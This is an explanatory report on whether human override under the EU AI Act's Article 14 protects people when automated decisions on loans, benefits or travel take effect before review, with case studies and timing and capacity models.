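# Automated decisions that take effect before human review, and whether they can still be overridden under the EU AI Act

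## The problem and the rules that govern it

Banks, employers, online platforms and border authorities use automated systems to make, or help make, decisions about individual people. These decisions often take effect before an employee or official has reviewed the case. The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its output if the system's use is classed as high-risk. The Act does not settle how much that ability helps someone whom a decision has already harmed.

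In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies online on a Monday for a mortgage she needs by Friday to buy a flat. The bank's scoring system refuses her within seconds because its data wrongly attribute someone else's debt to her. She complains, and three weeks later an employee opens the file, sees the mistake and cancels the refusal. The employee has done what a human overseer is supposed to do, and the bank's records are now correct, but the seller found another buyer two weeks ago. The case raises the question of what a power to override is worth when a decision takes effect before a human reviews it.

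The refusal is the system's output. The effect is the resulting change in the woman's situation. She has no loan from Monday and no flat from Friday. Losing the flat is an irreversible effect because no later correction can bring it back. The intervention window is the time between the output and the irreversible effect, here four days. An override is a human act that replaces or cancels an output. An override within the window would have prevented the harm, but the one made after three weeks only corrected the decision. The woman got later review, meaning that a person examined her case after the output had taken effect, and only because she asked. Under prior review, someone would have examined it before the refusal went out.

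### Who has duties, and for which systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems face the strictest duties short of a ban, including human oversight.

Two kinds of organisation carry those duties. The provider builds an AI system, or pays someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. The deployer uses it. If the bank bought its scoring model from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the model itself, it is both. The split matters for overrides because one company may design the screen on which a refusal can be cancelled, while another decides who uses that screen and how many minutes they have for each case.

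A deployer can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it repurposed a general-purpose chatbot to grade loan applicants.

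There are two routes into the high-risk class. One runs through product safety law and covers, for example, AI components in machines that need an outside safety assessment. The other is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, and this is where lending, work and borders belong. The entries, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page reproduces them, are quite specific:

- Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud.
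- Point 4 covers recruitment. It also covers systems that make decisions on the terms, promotion or termination of work relationships, allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Software that closes a courier's account would normally fall here.
- Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. The identification entry leaves out the verification of travel documents.

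The entries on the list depend on a system's purpose, not on how quickly or badly its output can hurt someone. The credit entry does not cover a model that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud, even though the freeze can leave a person without rent money the same afternoon. It also excludes company loans, because it concerns natural persons. The European Commission applies this exclusion even where the bank checks the owner who backs the company's loan.

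The Act also covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The European Commission points out in the draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A program that rejects every applicant below a fixed income may well fall outside it, even though the rejection affects the applicant just as much. Data protection law does not depend on the definition, which is one reason it matters so much for this subject.

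### A human sign-off does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk duties by saying that its system only recommends and an employee decides. Classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III, and human sign-off on the output does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it exempted a system from the high-risk duties.

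The wording of Annex III supports the Commission here. The credit entry covers systems that *evaluate* creditworthiness, and a scoring model does that whether or not somebody approves the result afterwards. The entry on asylum and visa applications covers systems that *assist* the authorities, which implies that a human makes the decision.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because it can help to show that the system itself has only a limited role. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if the system does no more than one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. But the exemption is never available to a system that performs profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated processing that evaluates personal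 aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, work performance, reliability or movements. It is hard to see how a system that scores individual borrowers or rates couriers could fall outside that definition.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* guidance gives the example of a system that reads licence plates and travel times and raises an alert about a named traveller whose journey took abnormally long. The alert sends that person to a second, closer check. The Commission treats the system as high-risk even if a human, or a second AI system, makes the final assessment, because the alert already affects how officers handle the traveller. By contrast, a system that only checks whether a visa file is complete, without scoring or flagging anyone, can use the exemption.

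The European Commission assesses several components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, so splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not avoid high-risk classification either. The same applies to AI agents that act in linked steps. In another of the Commission's border examples, a statistical module produces only overstay rates by route and season, and a simple non-AI rules engine applies those rates to named travellers. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is.

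The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's calendar of the Act. It published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have done so. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the point about human sign-off is unlikely to change, because it follows closely from the text of the Act.

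Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so meaningful human involvement can take a decision outside the rule. A bank employee's involvement may therefore matter under the GDPR without changing how the AI Act classifies the bank's system.

### What applies in December 2026

The duty to make high-risk systems open to human override does not yet apply to anyone.

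The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, listed in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The first bans have applied since February 2025. The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and most of the provisions on penalties followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

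The duties for Annex III systems were also due to start that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, it moved the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed part of the Act includes Article 14, on human oversight.

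The legislators' stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act needs. The standards matter because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for what counts as an adequate override.

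For systems already in use the wait may be much longer, and for some it may never end. Article 111 of the Act, which the Omnibus also amended, sets the dates. They appear here as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page gives them, combined with the new starting date for Annex III:

| Annex III system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| In service for the first time on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
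| Already in service before that date, private use | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Already in service before that date, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Component of one of the EU's large-scale IT systems in Annex X, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The row on private use is the most worrying. If the bank in the mortgage case puts its scoring system into service in spring 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, the Act's oversight duties will not apply to that system. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, which the Commission's draft guidelines still give. The Omnibus postponed it by sixteen months, so companies have longer to introduce systems that they can keep outside the rules. Article 111 does not say what makes a change "significant", so neither a lender that retrains its model every few months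 nor its customers can tell from the article whether retraining counts.

Public authorities have no such permanent exemption. A national border authority that already uses a traveller risk score must comply by August 2030, or sooner if the system's design changes significantly. The deadline for the Annex X systems, which include the EU's shared databases for visas and travel authorisations, is the end of that year.

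The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is also unfinished. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on it until 15 January 2027. Certain deployers must complete this assessment, a study of possible harm, before they start using a high-risk system. That duty also begins on 2 December 2027. Until then, someone refused a loan by an automated system has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

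### In the loop, on the loop, and what "feasible" means

People who design or write about human oversight often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", neither of which appears in Article 14. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

In the mortgage case, a human in the loop would mean that the refusal waits until a credit officer confirms it. A human on the loop might be an officer who watches a dashboard of refusal rates and can halt the system when the figures look wrong. That officer could well notice that the model had started to refuse everyone from one postcode, but one woman with somebody else's debt on her file would not show up on the dashboard. A human on the loop therefore helps with individual errors only if something brings the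 specific case to that person's attention within the intervention window.

Involving a person in the decision does not guarantee protection either. An officer who must approve each decision but has only ten seconds per file does not have time to review it. Waiting for a review can also cause harm. A traveller flagged by a system may miss a flight while an officer carefully examines the flag.

So we cannot tell from either label whether an override would have helped. "Feasible override" would be a better name for what matters, but the Act does not use that term. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the word "feasible" occurs once, in a requirement that providers build oversight measures into a high-risk system "when technically feasible". The phrase concerns what engineers can build before the system goes on the market, not whether an employee can stop a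 particular refusal at a given time.

For an override to be feasible in that practical sense, the answer to each of four questions has to be yes.

1. Is it technically possible? The bank's software must let someone cancel or replace the refusal. A field for comments is not enough.
2. Is it in time? The employee must be able to act before the irreversible effect, which in this case means by Friday.
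3. Is it within the reviewer's power and competence? The employee needs the authority to decide against the score, and enough knowledge and information to see that the debt belongs to someone else.
4. Is it legally effective? Cancelling the refusal must actually change the woman's position. If it only allows her to apply again, at whatever interest rate the bank now charges, she has gained rather little.

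The bank in the example had working software and a competent employee with the authority to cancel the refusal. It still failed because of timing, and it could not have learned this from the words "technically feasible".

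## How an output becomes harm before anyone reviews it

The refusal in the mortgage case began as a number in the bank's database. It harmed the woman only after several further steps, some of them outside the bank. Most automated decisions go through a similar series of steps.

1. Data. The bank receives a credit record that contains someone else's debt. An employee who compared the record with the woman's identity papers could catch the mistake, but nobody has a reason to do so yet.
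2. Output. The scoring model turns the record into a score.
3. Rule or threshold. Software compares the score with a cut-off that a manager chose earlier. Anything below the cut-off becomes a refusal, which the bank could send to an employee at this point.
4. Action. The software closes the application and emails the woman. Sometimes another organisation acts instead, as when an airline turns away a passenger because of a government list. Prior review has to happen before this step.
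5. Effect on the person. The woman has no loan. An override still helps, because the seller will wait until Friday.
6. Further effects. The seller accepts another buyer. The loss of the flat is irreversible, and it may bring other losses with it, such as the fee she paid a surveyor.

People work at many stages of this process without looking at individual cases. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh that divides automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. A manager who sets the cut-off affects thousands of applicants without seeing their files. An investigator does see a file, but only after a possible problem has arisen.

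### The child benefit suspensions

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reconstructs each step from output to harm in a 2025 case at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, and simple record matching might not count as AI anyway, but the sequence of events is the same.

The data came from airlines through the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. They record intended travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. The Home Office matched the data against child benefit claimants and passed on to HMRC those who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. After some early checks, HMRC suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the parents asking for evidence that they lived in the UK.

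In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before any suspension. HMRC could not get experienced staff for the full rollout, so it used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, while keeping the suspension at the beginning.

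HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in its crackdown on Child Benefit fraud. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were eligible or dropped out after payroll checks. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home overland through Ireland appeared never to have returned. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning.

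Later review did correct errors, but slowly. The rollout began in August, and by mid-November HMRC had completed about 76% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour. It could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it made the payroll check the first step again and gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

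### How one flag becomes many

HMRC could at least restore the payments itself. That becomes harder when other organisations have copied the output.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent years dealing with such copies. In November 2004 an FBI agent put her on the US no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014) explains how the system worked. An official ticked boxes on a nomination form, and a central database then automatically exported the entry to the lists the official had selected. Airlines, visa officers and border inspectors used those lists, and the database also fed lists in Canada and Australia.

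Police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 and held her for about two hours. Officials then noticed that she did not belong on the no-fly list. They overrode the flag by taking her name off it, and she flew the next day.

On 31 January the State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa, and in March she could not board a flight back to the United States. An official explained in an email that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later". The visa office had a stack of such cases with almost no evidence in them and no time to call the FBI agent behind each one, so it treated an open investigation as enough to revoke a visa. Ibrahim had still not been able to return by the time of the judgment nine years later.

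The judge thought it reasonable to trace Ibrahim's visa trouble to the original form. The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred* quotes the judge's comparison of a flag in linked databases to "a bad credit report that will never go away". A correction has to reach every organisation that received the flag, and deleting the flag is not enough if one of them has already made its own decision. Airport officials could clear Ibrahim to fly, but that did not restore her visa.

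### Four degrees of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring a situation exactly. The paper is about AI agents that change files and databases, but its requirements carry over well to decisions about people. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever made the change must be able to reverse it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

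The bank in the mortgage case meets the first two requirements but fails the third because the seller acted on the missing loan. In Ibrahim's case, the officials who corrected the no-fly list also lacked the power to restore the visa.

Effects on people fall into four groups:

- Fully reversible. An employee cancels the refusal an hour after the software issued it, the application continues, and nobody outside the bank has reacted.
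- Reversible at a cost. A parent gets all the missed benefit payments, but has run up overdraft charges in the meantime. Somebody can repay those too.
- Formally reversible while the loss remains. A delivery platform reinstates a courier's account after three weeks. The courier can work again, but the override does not bring back three weeks of earnings.
- Irreversible. The flat belongs to someone else, or the traveller has missed a funeral. Money may compensate for some of this, but it does not restore what the person lost.

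The same decision can move down this list as time passes. The mortgage refusal is fully reversible on Monday afternoon but irreversible by Saturday. Reversibility also depends on the applicant. Someone refinancing a home with no deadline may lose only a little interest from a refusal that makes another applicant lose a flat. A deployer therefore cannot assign one fixed degree of reversibility to all loan refusals.

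The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal agencies' automated decisions into four levels, from those with effects that are "reversible and brief" to those with effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

However, the level comes from a questionnaire in which reversibility has limited weight. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as of May 2026, the 20 questions on impact, including those on reversibility and duration, are worth at most 52 of 169 points, or 31%. The third level, at which the rules require a human decision, starts at 51%. An agency that gave the worst possible answer to every impact question would still need points from other areas, such as the data the system uses, to reach that level.

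The AI Act has a stricter formula in *Article 7*, which lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. One criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The article also excludes claims for damages from the forms of redress that the Commission takes into account. Both points suggest that the legislators did not regard a corrected record or a later payment as equivalent to avoiding the harm. But Article 7 governs the Commission's changes to the list and does not set a deadline for a bank to review a refusal.

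### The timing condition

An override prevents an irreversible effect only if

time to notice + time to review + time to act < intervention window.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Each step uses some of the time available before the output causes harm.

Suppose the woman in the mortgage case complains on Tuesday, one day after the refusal. An employee needs six minutes to see that the debt is not hers and an hour to reopen the application. This work fits easily into four days, but the bank took three weeks because her complaint sat in a queue. The time to review therefore has to include the waiting, which is often nearly all of it.

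Even when there is no review queue, an override can come too late if nobody notices the error in time. The US government did not tell people that it had put them on the no-fly list. Ibrahim found out at the ticket counter, when the airline refused to let her board. A faster review could not have prevented her arrest, because nobody knew there was anything to review. Only a check before the database exported her name would have helped.

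The time available for a review can also be hard to determine in practice. The bank can measure how long its reviews take, but it may not know that the woman needs the money by Friday unless it asks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about using AI to build and defend software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision. This comparison is a useful warning sign, but it can miss many late reviews. If the median review takes three days and every applicant has four, up to half of the reviews could still come too late.

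### The capacity condition

The second condition is that staff can do all the reviews needed each day. If they can't, a queue forms. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each review takes and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L is larger than C, either some cases get no review or each gets a less thorough one.

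Less thorough review is harder to see from outside, because someone still approves every file. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners have fewer hours for each application. They search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

In an invented example, a bank's system issues 1,000 refusals a day, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. Eight reviewers work 7 hours each and spend 6 minutes on each case, so they can review 560 cases a day. If they pick cases at random, they will see about 28 of the wrong refusals. If they spot 60% of those errors, they stop about 17. The other 33 wrong refusals take effect, 22 without any review and 11 after a reviewer missed the mistake.

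The table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Wrong refusals per day | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 15 reviewers instead of 8 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 minutes per review instead of 6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Reviewers spot 90% of errors instead of 60% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2.5% of refusals are wrong instead of 5% | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| 2,000 refusals a day instead of 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 83 |

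Halving the system's error rate leaves the fewest people with a wrong refusal, though reviewers then stop only 8 wrong refusals a day. Doubling the number of refusals leaves the most, and reviewers still stop 17 a day. A bank that judged its oversight by the number of successful overrides would therefore think its oversight had got worse in the first case and stayed the same in the second.

In the table, halving the review time works as well as adding seven employees, but only on the assumption that reviewers still catch the same share of errors. If that share fell below about 34%, the bank would stop fewer wrong refusals than before, even though it reviewed every file. The 60% detection rate is also an assumption, and the rate for real reviewers would have to be measured. Once the bank has enough staff to review every file, reviewers can stop more than 30 wrong refusals only by catching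 a larger share of the errors.

The assumption that reviewers select files at random is also worth changing. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by a measure of how strongly bias had affected them. The top 5% of the ranking contained 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% in a random selection. With a ranking that good, the bank's reviewers would find about 28 wrong refusals in the first 50 files, which would take five hours. Finding that many at random would take all 56 hours they have. But the hiring ranking was designed to find one kind of error, bias, and a refusal based on someone else's debt might not look suspicious.

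All these figures also assume that reviews finish within the intervention window. If half of the wrong refusals had caused an irreversible loss before review, reviewers would still record 17 corrections a day but would prevent only about eight losses.

A shortage of capacity makes this worse every day. Suppose the bank queues the 440 cases that its staff cannot reach each day and works through them in order. After five working days the queue holds 2,200 cases, nearly four days of work. An applicant whom the system refuses the following Monday, and who needs the money by Friday, could easily miss the deadline. If the system refused her a week later and she needed the money by that Friday, the review would come too late.

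Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity gains 2.6 years. Naito is writing about patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit as much as they like, but a bank has more control over how many decisions it automates.

### Gates and switches

The 440 refusals that nobody has reviewed are handled according to how the bank has set up its process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sharpen the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the human.

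If an output does not take effect until a human has reviewed it, the human is in the loop. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. If the output takes effect before review, a human who can still step in is on the loop. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

An officer who must confirm each refusal before it goes out is a gate, even if the officer confirms them all without reading. If refusals go out at noon unless the officer objects, the officer is a switch. Baum and Laux argue that these two arrangements differ in kind, although an older and widely used scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels. The capacity example supports their argument, because the 440 refusals wait with a gate but all take effect with a switch.

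A gate that holds a decision until someone reviews it protects people from losing what they already have, but does much less for someone who needs an approval. With a gate, the parents in the child benefit case would have kept their payments while they waited for a review. The woman in the mortgage case needs an approval by Friday, so a refusal held in a queue does her as much harm as one sent immediately.

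Baum and Laux also divide corrective involvement by whether the human can intervene before the individual output takes effect, however long that takes. If a bank holds all refusals overnight and an officer checks them before release, the officer can still correct each one. An officer who audits last week's refusals can only influence future decisions, for example by having the model retrained. People can also set limits in advance, which may be the only option when a system acts too fast for anyone to step in. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake.

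This account needs amending because it treats "taking effect" as a single moment. Cancelling the mortgage refusal on Wednesday, after it had taken effect, would still have saved the purchase. To work, a corrective override must therefore come before the irreversible effect, which may occur days after the first effect or at the same moment.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A review after three weeks could not reduce the risk substantially for the woman in the mortgage case. It could still count as oversight of the scoring system, but only if the bank used it to find out how the wrong debt got into the file and whether other applicants had the same problem.

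## What Article 14 requires of an override

Article 14 of the AI Act sets requirements for how providers design high-risk systems. It does not oblige a bank to override any decision, and it gives no right of review to a person the system has refused. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of human oversight, notes that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override, not just one who is present. But the article sets no time limit. The bank in the mortgage case has a competent employee who can cancel refusals, but only after three weeks. Whether its system would comply depends on how a few words in the article are interpreted.

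### Effective oversight and its aim

Paragraph 1, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That period is the system's working life, which may be years. A bank that cancels an automated refusal in the third week does so while the system is in use, so this wording does not set a time limit for intervening.

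The word "effectively" could require more, but the Act does not define it. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms. By that standard, the late correction in the mortgage case achieved nothing for the woman. A delivery platform that reinstates a wrongly blocked courier after three days instead of three weeks does better, because the courier is still harmed but much less.

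Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. For example, a credit file can contain somebody else's debt even when all of these requirements are met. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, including the right to have wrong data corrected, although there is no fundamental right to a mortgage.

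The aim of human oversight also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a software company sells a model that ranks loan applications for officers to read, and a bank connects it to the email server so that applicants with low scores automatically receive refusals. If the company could reasonably have foreseen this use, it must design the oversight to account for it.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A scoring model that sends refusals by itself therefore needs stronger measures than one that shows a score to a loan officer, even if both assess the same loans. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a queue that holds certain refusals, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as an officer's check before refusals go out. Either type may be enough on its own.

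### Four verbs and when each is possible

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge: overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on the system's output), and interpret that output. Points (d) and (e) cover the actions overseers must be able to take.

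Point (d), the override provision, requires that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs, which ordinarily describe actions taken at different times.

| Verb | What the overseer does | When this is possible | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not use | Decides the case without the system | Before there is an output | An officer assesses the application by hand |
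| Disregard | Gives the output no weight | After the output, if a person still has to decide | An officer sees the low score and lends anyway |
| Override | Puts another result in place of the output | Before or after the effect | An officer turns the refusal into an approval, on Tuesday or three weeks later |
| Reverse | Cancels an output that has already taken effect | After the effect | An employee withdraws the refusal three weeks later |

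Overriding and reversing an output overlap, since a late override is hard to tell apart from a reversal. If refusals go out automatically, an officer who disregards the score changes nothing. An overseer can disregard an output only where a human decision comes between the output and its effect. A provider of a fully automatic system would have to argue that the "or" in point (d) lets it offer only some of the four abilities. That reading is possible, but under the provision the overseer decides, which suggests that the provider should not choose which abilities to offer.

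Article 14(4)(d) refers to disregarding, overriding or reversing the system's output, but doesn't mention reversing its effects. An employee who withdraws the refusal has therefore completely reversed the output, even though the flat belongs to someone else.

Because point (d) applies "in any particular situation", checking only overall results would hardly satisfy it on its own. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes oversight in which an AI system decides on pay rises and people check only that the results as a whole keep to a set level of parity. Such a check may be useful, but the overseer could not change one employee's result.

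Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for providers of recruitment software to ask themselves. One question is how the system allows "timely disregard, override, or reversal following an alert". Article 14 does not contain the word "timely". Punzi and colleagues evidently thought these actions would be of little use if they came late, but they do not suggest how many hours or days would count as timely.

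The question also applies only when the system raises an alert. Someone else's debt in the woman's file would look like any other debt, so a system might never flag the file, and a fast procedure for flagged cases would not have reached her. Another of the questions fits this gap better, namely whether overseers can correct outputs outside the exceptional cases the provider defined in advance, for example when the software has misread a CV. That is close to what went wrong in the mortgage case, where the model worked normally on a false record.

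### What stopping the system leaves in place

Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". This makes sense for a machine such as a saw, because stopping it prevents injury.

What counts as a safe state is less obvious for a lending system. When the system stops, applications wait, and an applicant with a Friday deadline can lose a flat because of the delay as easily as because of a refusal. A halt is safe for her only if people quickly take over the undecided cases.

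Stopping the system also does not reverse outputs it has already produced. In the invented example of a bank that issues 1,000 refusals a day, 33 wrong refusals took effect every day despite the reviewers. If a manager stops the system after three days, that prevents further wrong refusals, but the 99 people already wrongly refused still have no loan and will not know that the bank has stopped the system.

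Punzi and colleagues include a question on how the provider handles cases that the system processed before a malfunction halted it. A good answer would need logs that show which outputs the fault could have affected, and somebody to reopen those cases, starting with the most urgent. Article 14(4)(e) does not require any of this. A provider would have to derive these requirements from the general duty of effective oversight or from its duty to manage risks.

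### The one place where the Act demands prior review

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A typical example is a camera system that identifies a wanted person in a crowd. The deployer may take "no action or decision" based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

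This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing happens to the person without the two reviewers. The intervention window is no longer a problem, since nothing takes effect until the review is finished, however long that takes. The drawback is that the person in the crowd may have left by then.

That burden may explain why the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force or border authority cannot make that judgement for itself, because the exception needs a basis in law. The exception covers "the requirement for a separate verification by at least two natural persons", which could mean that one person must still check the match or that nobody has to. Even if nobody has to, paragraphs 1 to 4 still apply, so the authority's system must allow effective oversight.

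### The case for accepting later correction

For every other high-risk system, Article 14 has two possible readings. On the correction reading, a system complies if overseers can cancel its outputs, even if only after they have taken effect. On the hold reading, some systems must keep an output from taking effect until a person has had a real chance to examine it.

The word "reverse" is the best evidence for the correction reading. Overseers can already disregard or override an output before it takes effect, so "reverse" adds something only if it covers outputs that have taken effect. Lawmakers would have had no reason to include it if they thought late cancellation was worthless.

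The Act also accepts that some high-risk systems make decisions themselves. Annex III lists systems that make decisions on promotion and dismissal. Article 14(4)(b) mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform decisions taken by people, which implies that other high-risk systems do more than inform. This is compatible with Baum and Laux's account, in which a person can oversee a system without taking part in every case.

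Article 14(5) strengthens this argument considerably because it shows that the lawmakers explicitly required prior review when they wanted it. The requirement covers only remote biometric identification, where at least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The words "in addition" suggest that the ordinary measures under paragraph 3 do not already include prior review. Article 14 has no similar provision for credit scoring or for software that closes couriers' accounts.

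The aim in paragraph 2 also does not clearly exclude later correction, because "minimise" is an alternative to "prevent". The platform that reinstates a courier after three days has limited some of the harm. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, supports the same reading. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it refers to people ensuring that the impacts of high-risk systems "are addressed over the system's lifecycle", which sounds more like continuing correction than a check before each decision.

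Finally, a general duty to hold outputs for human review would be very burdensome. The bank with 1,000 refusals a day can review little more than half of them. Lawmakers who intended such a duty would probably have stated it explicitly.

### The case for a hold

The hold reading is based on the purpose of the abilities in paragraph 4, which systems must provide "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". On this reading, an ability that matches the wording of point (d) but cannot serve the aim of paragraph 2 is not enough.

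Suppose a platform's software cancels couriers' shifts ten minutes before they start, and its reviewers answer complaints the next day. The reviewers have a working "reverse" button, but it can only restore a courier's record, not save the shift. If the platform also doesn't pay for lost shifts, the reviewers neither prevent the harm nor reduce it. On the correction reading, people could still "effectively oversee" this system, but it is hard to see what "effectively" would then mean.

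Paragraph 2 also refers to preventing or minimising risks, and a risk concerns something that may still happen. Once the seller has found another buyer, the woman in the mortgage case is no longer at risk of losing the flat because she has already lost it. A correction can still reduce the risk for later applicants, but point (d) is about particular situations such as hers.

Recital 73 also supports this side. It says overseers should have help deciding "if, when and how to intervene in order to avoid negative consequences", and nobody can avoid a consequence that has already occurred. Article 7 does not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, which makes it even harder to argue that lawmakers considered later correction sufficient in every case.

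Article 14(5) requires two people to review every match, whatever the provider's assessment of the risk. A hold under paragraph 3 would depend on the risk, might need only one reviewer and could cover a small share of outputs for a few hours. Lawmakers imposed the fixed rule on one technology, but that does not show that paragraph 3 can never lead to prior review of another. The words "in addition" are also consistent with this reading, because the second reviewer is an addition even where paragraph 3 already requires a first.

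The Spanish AI supervisory agency has come closest to adopting the hold reading. Its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes human intervention in every action before it takes effect from supervision afterwards with the possibility of reversal. It usually recommends intervention beforehand for high-risk systems, even those that handle many cases. It does "not particularly" recommend relying on later reversal, because effects on fundamental rights may be hard to undo.

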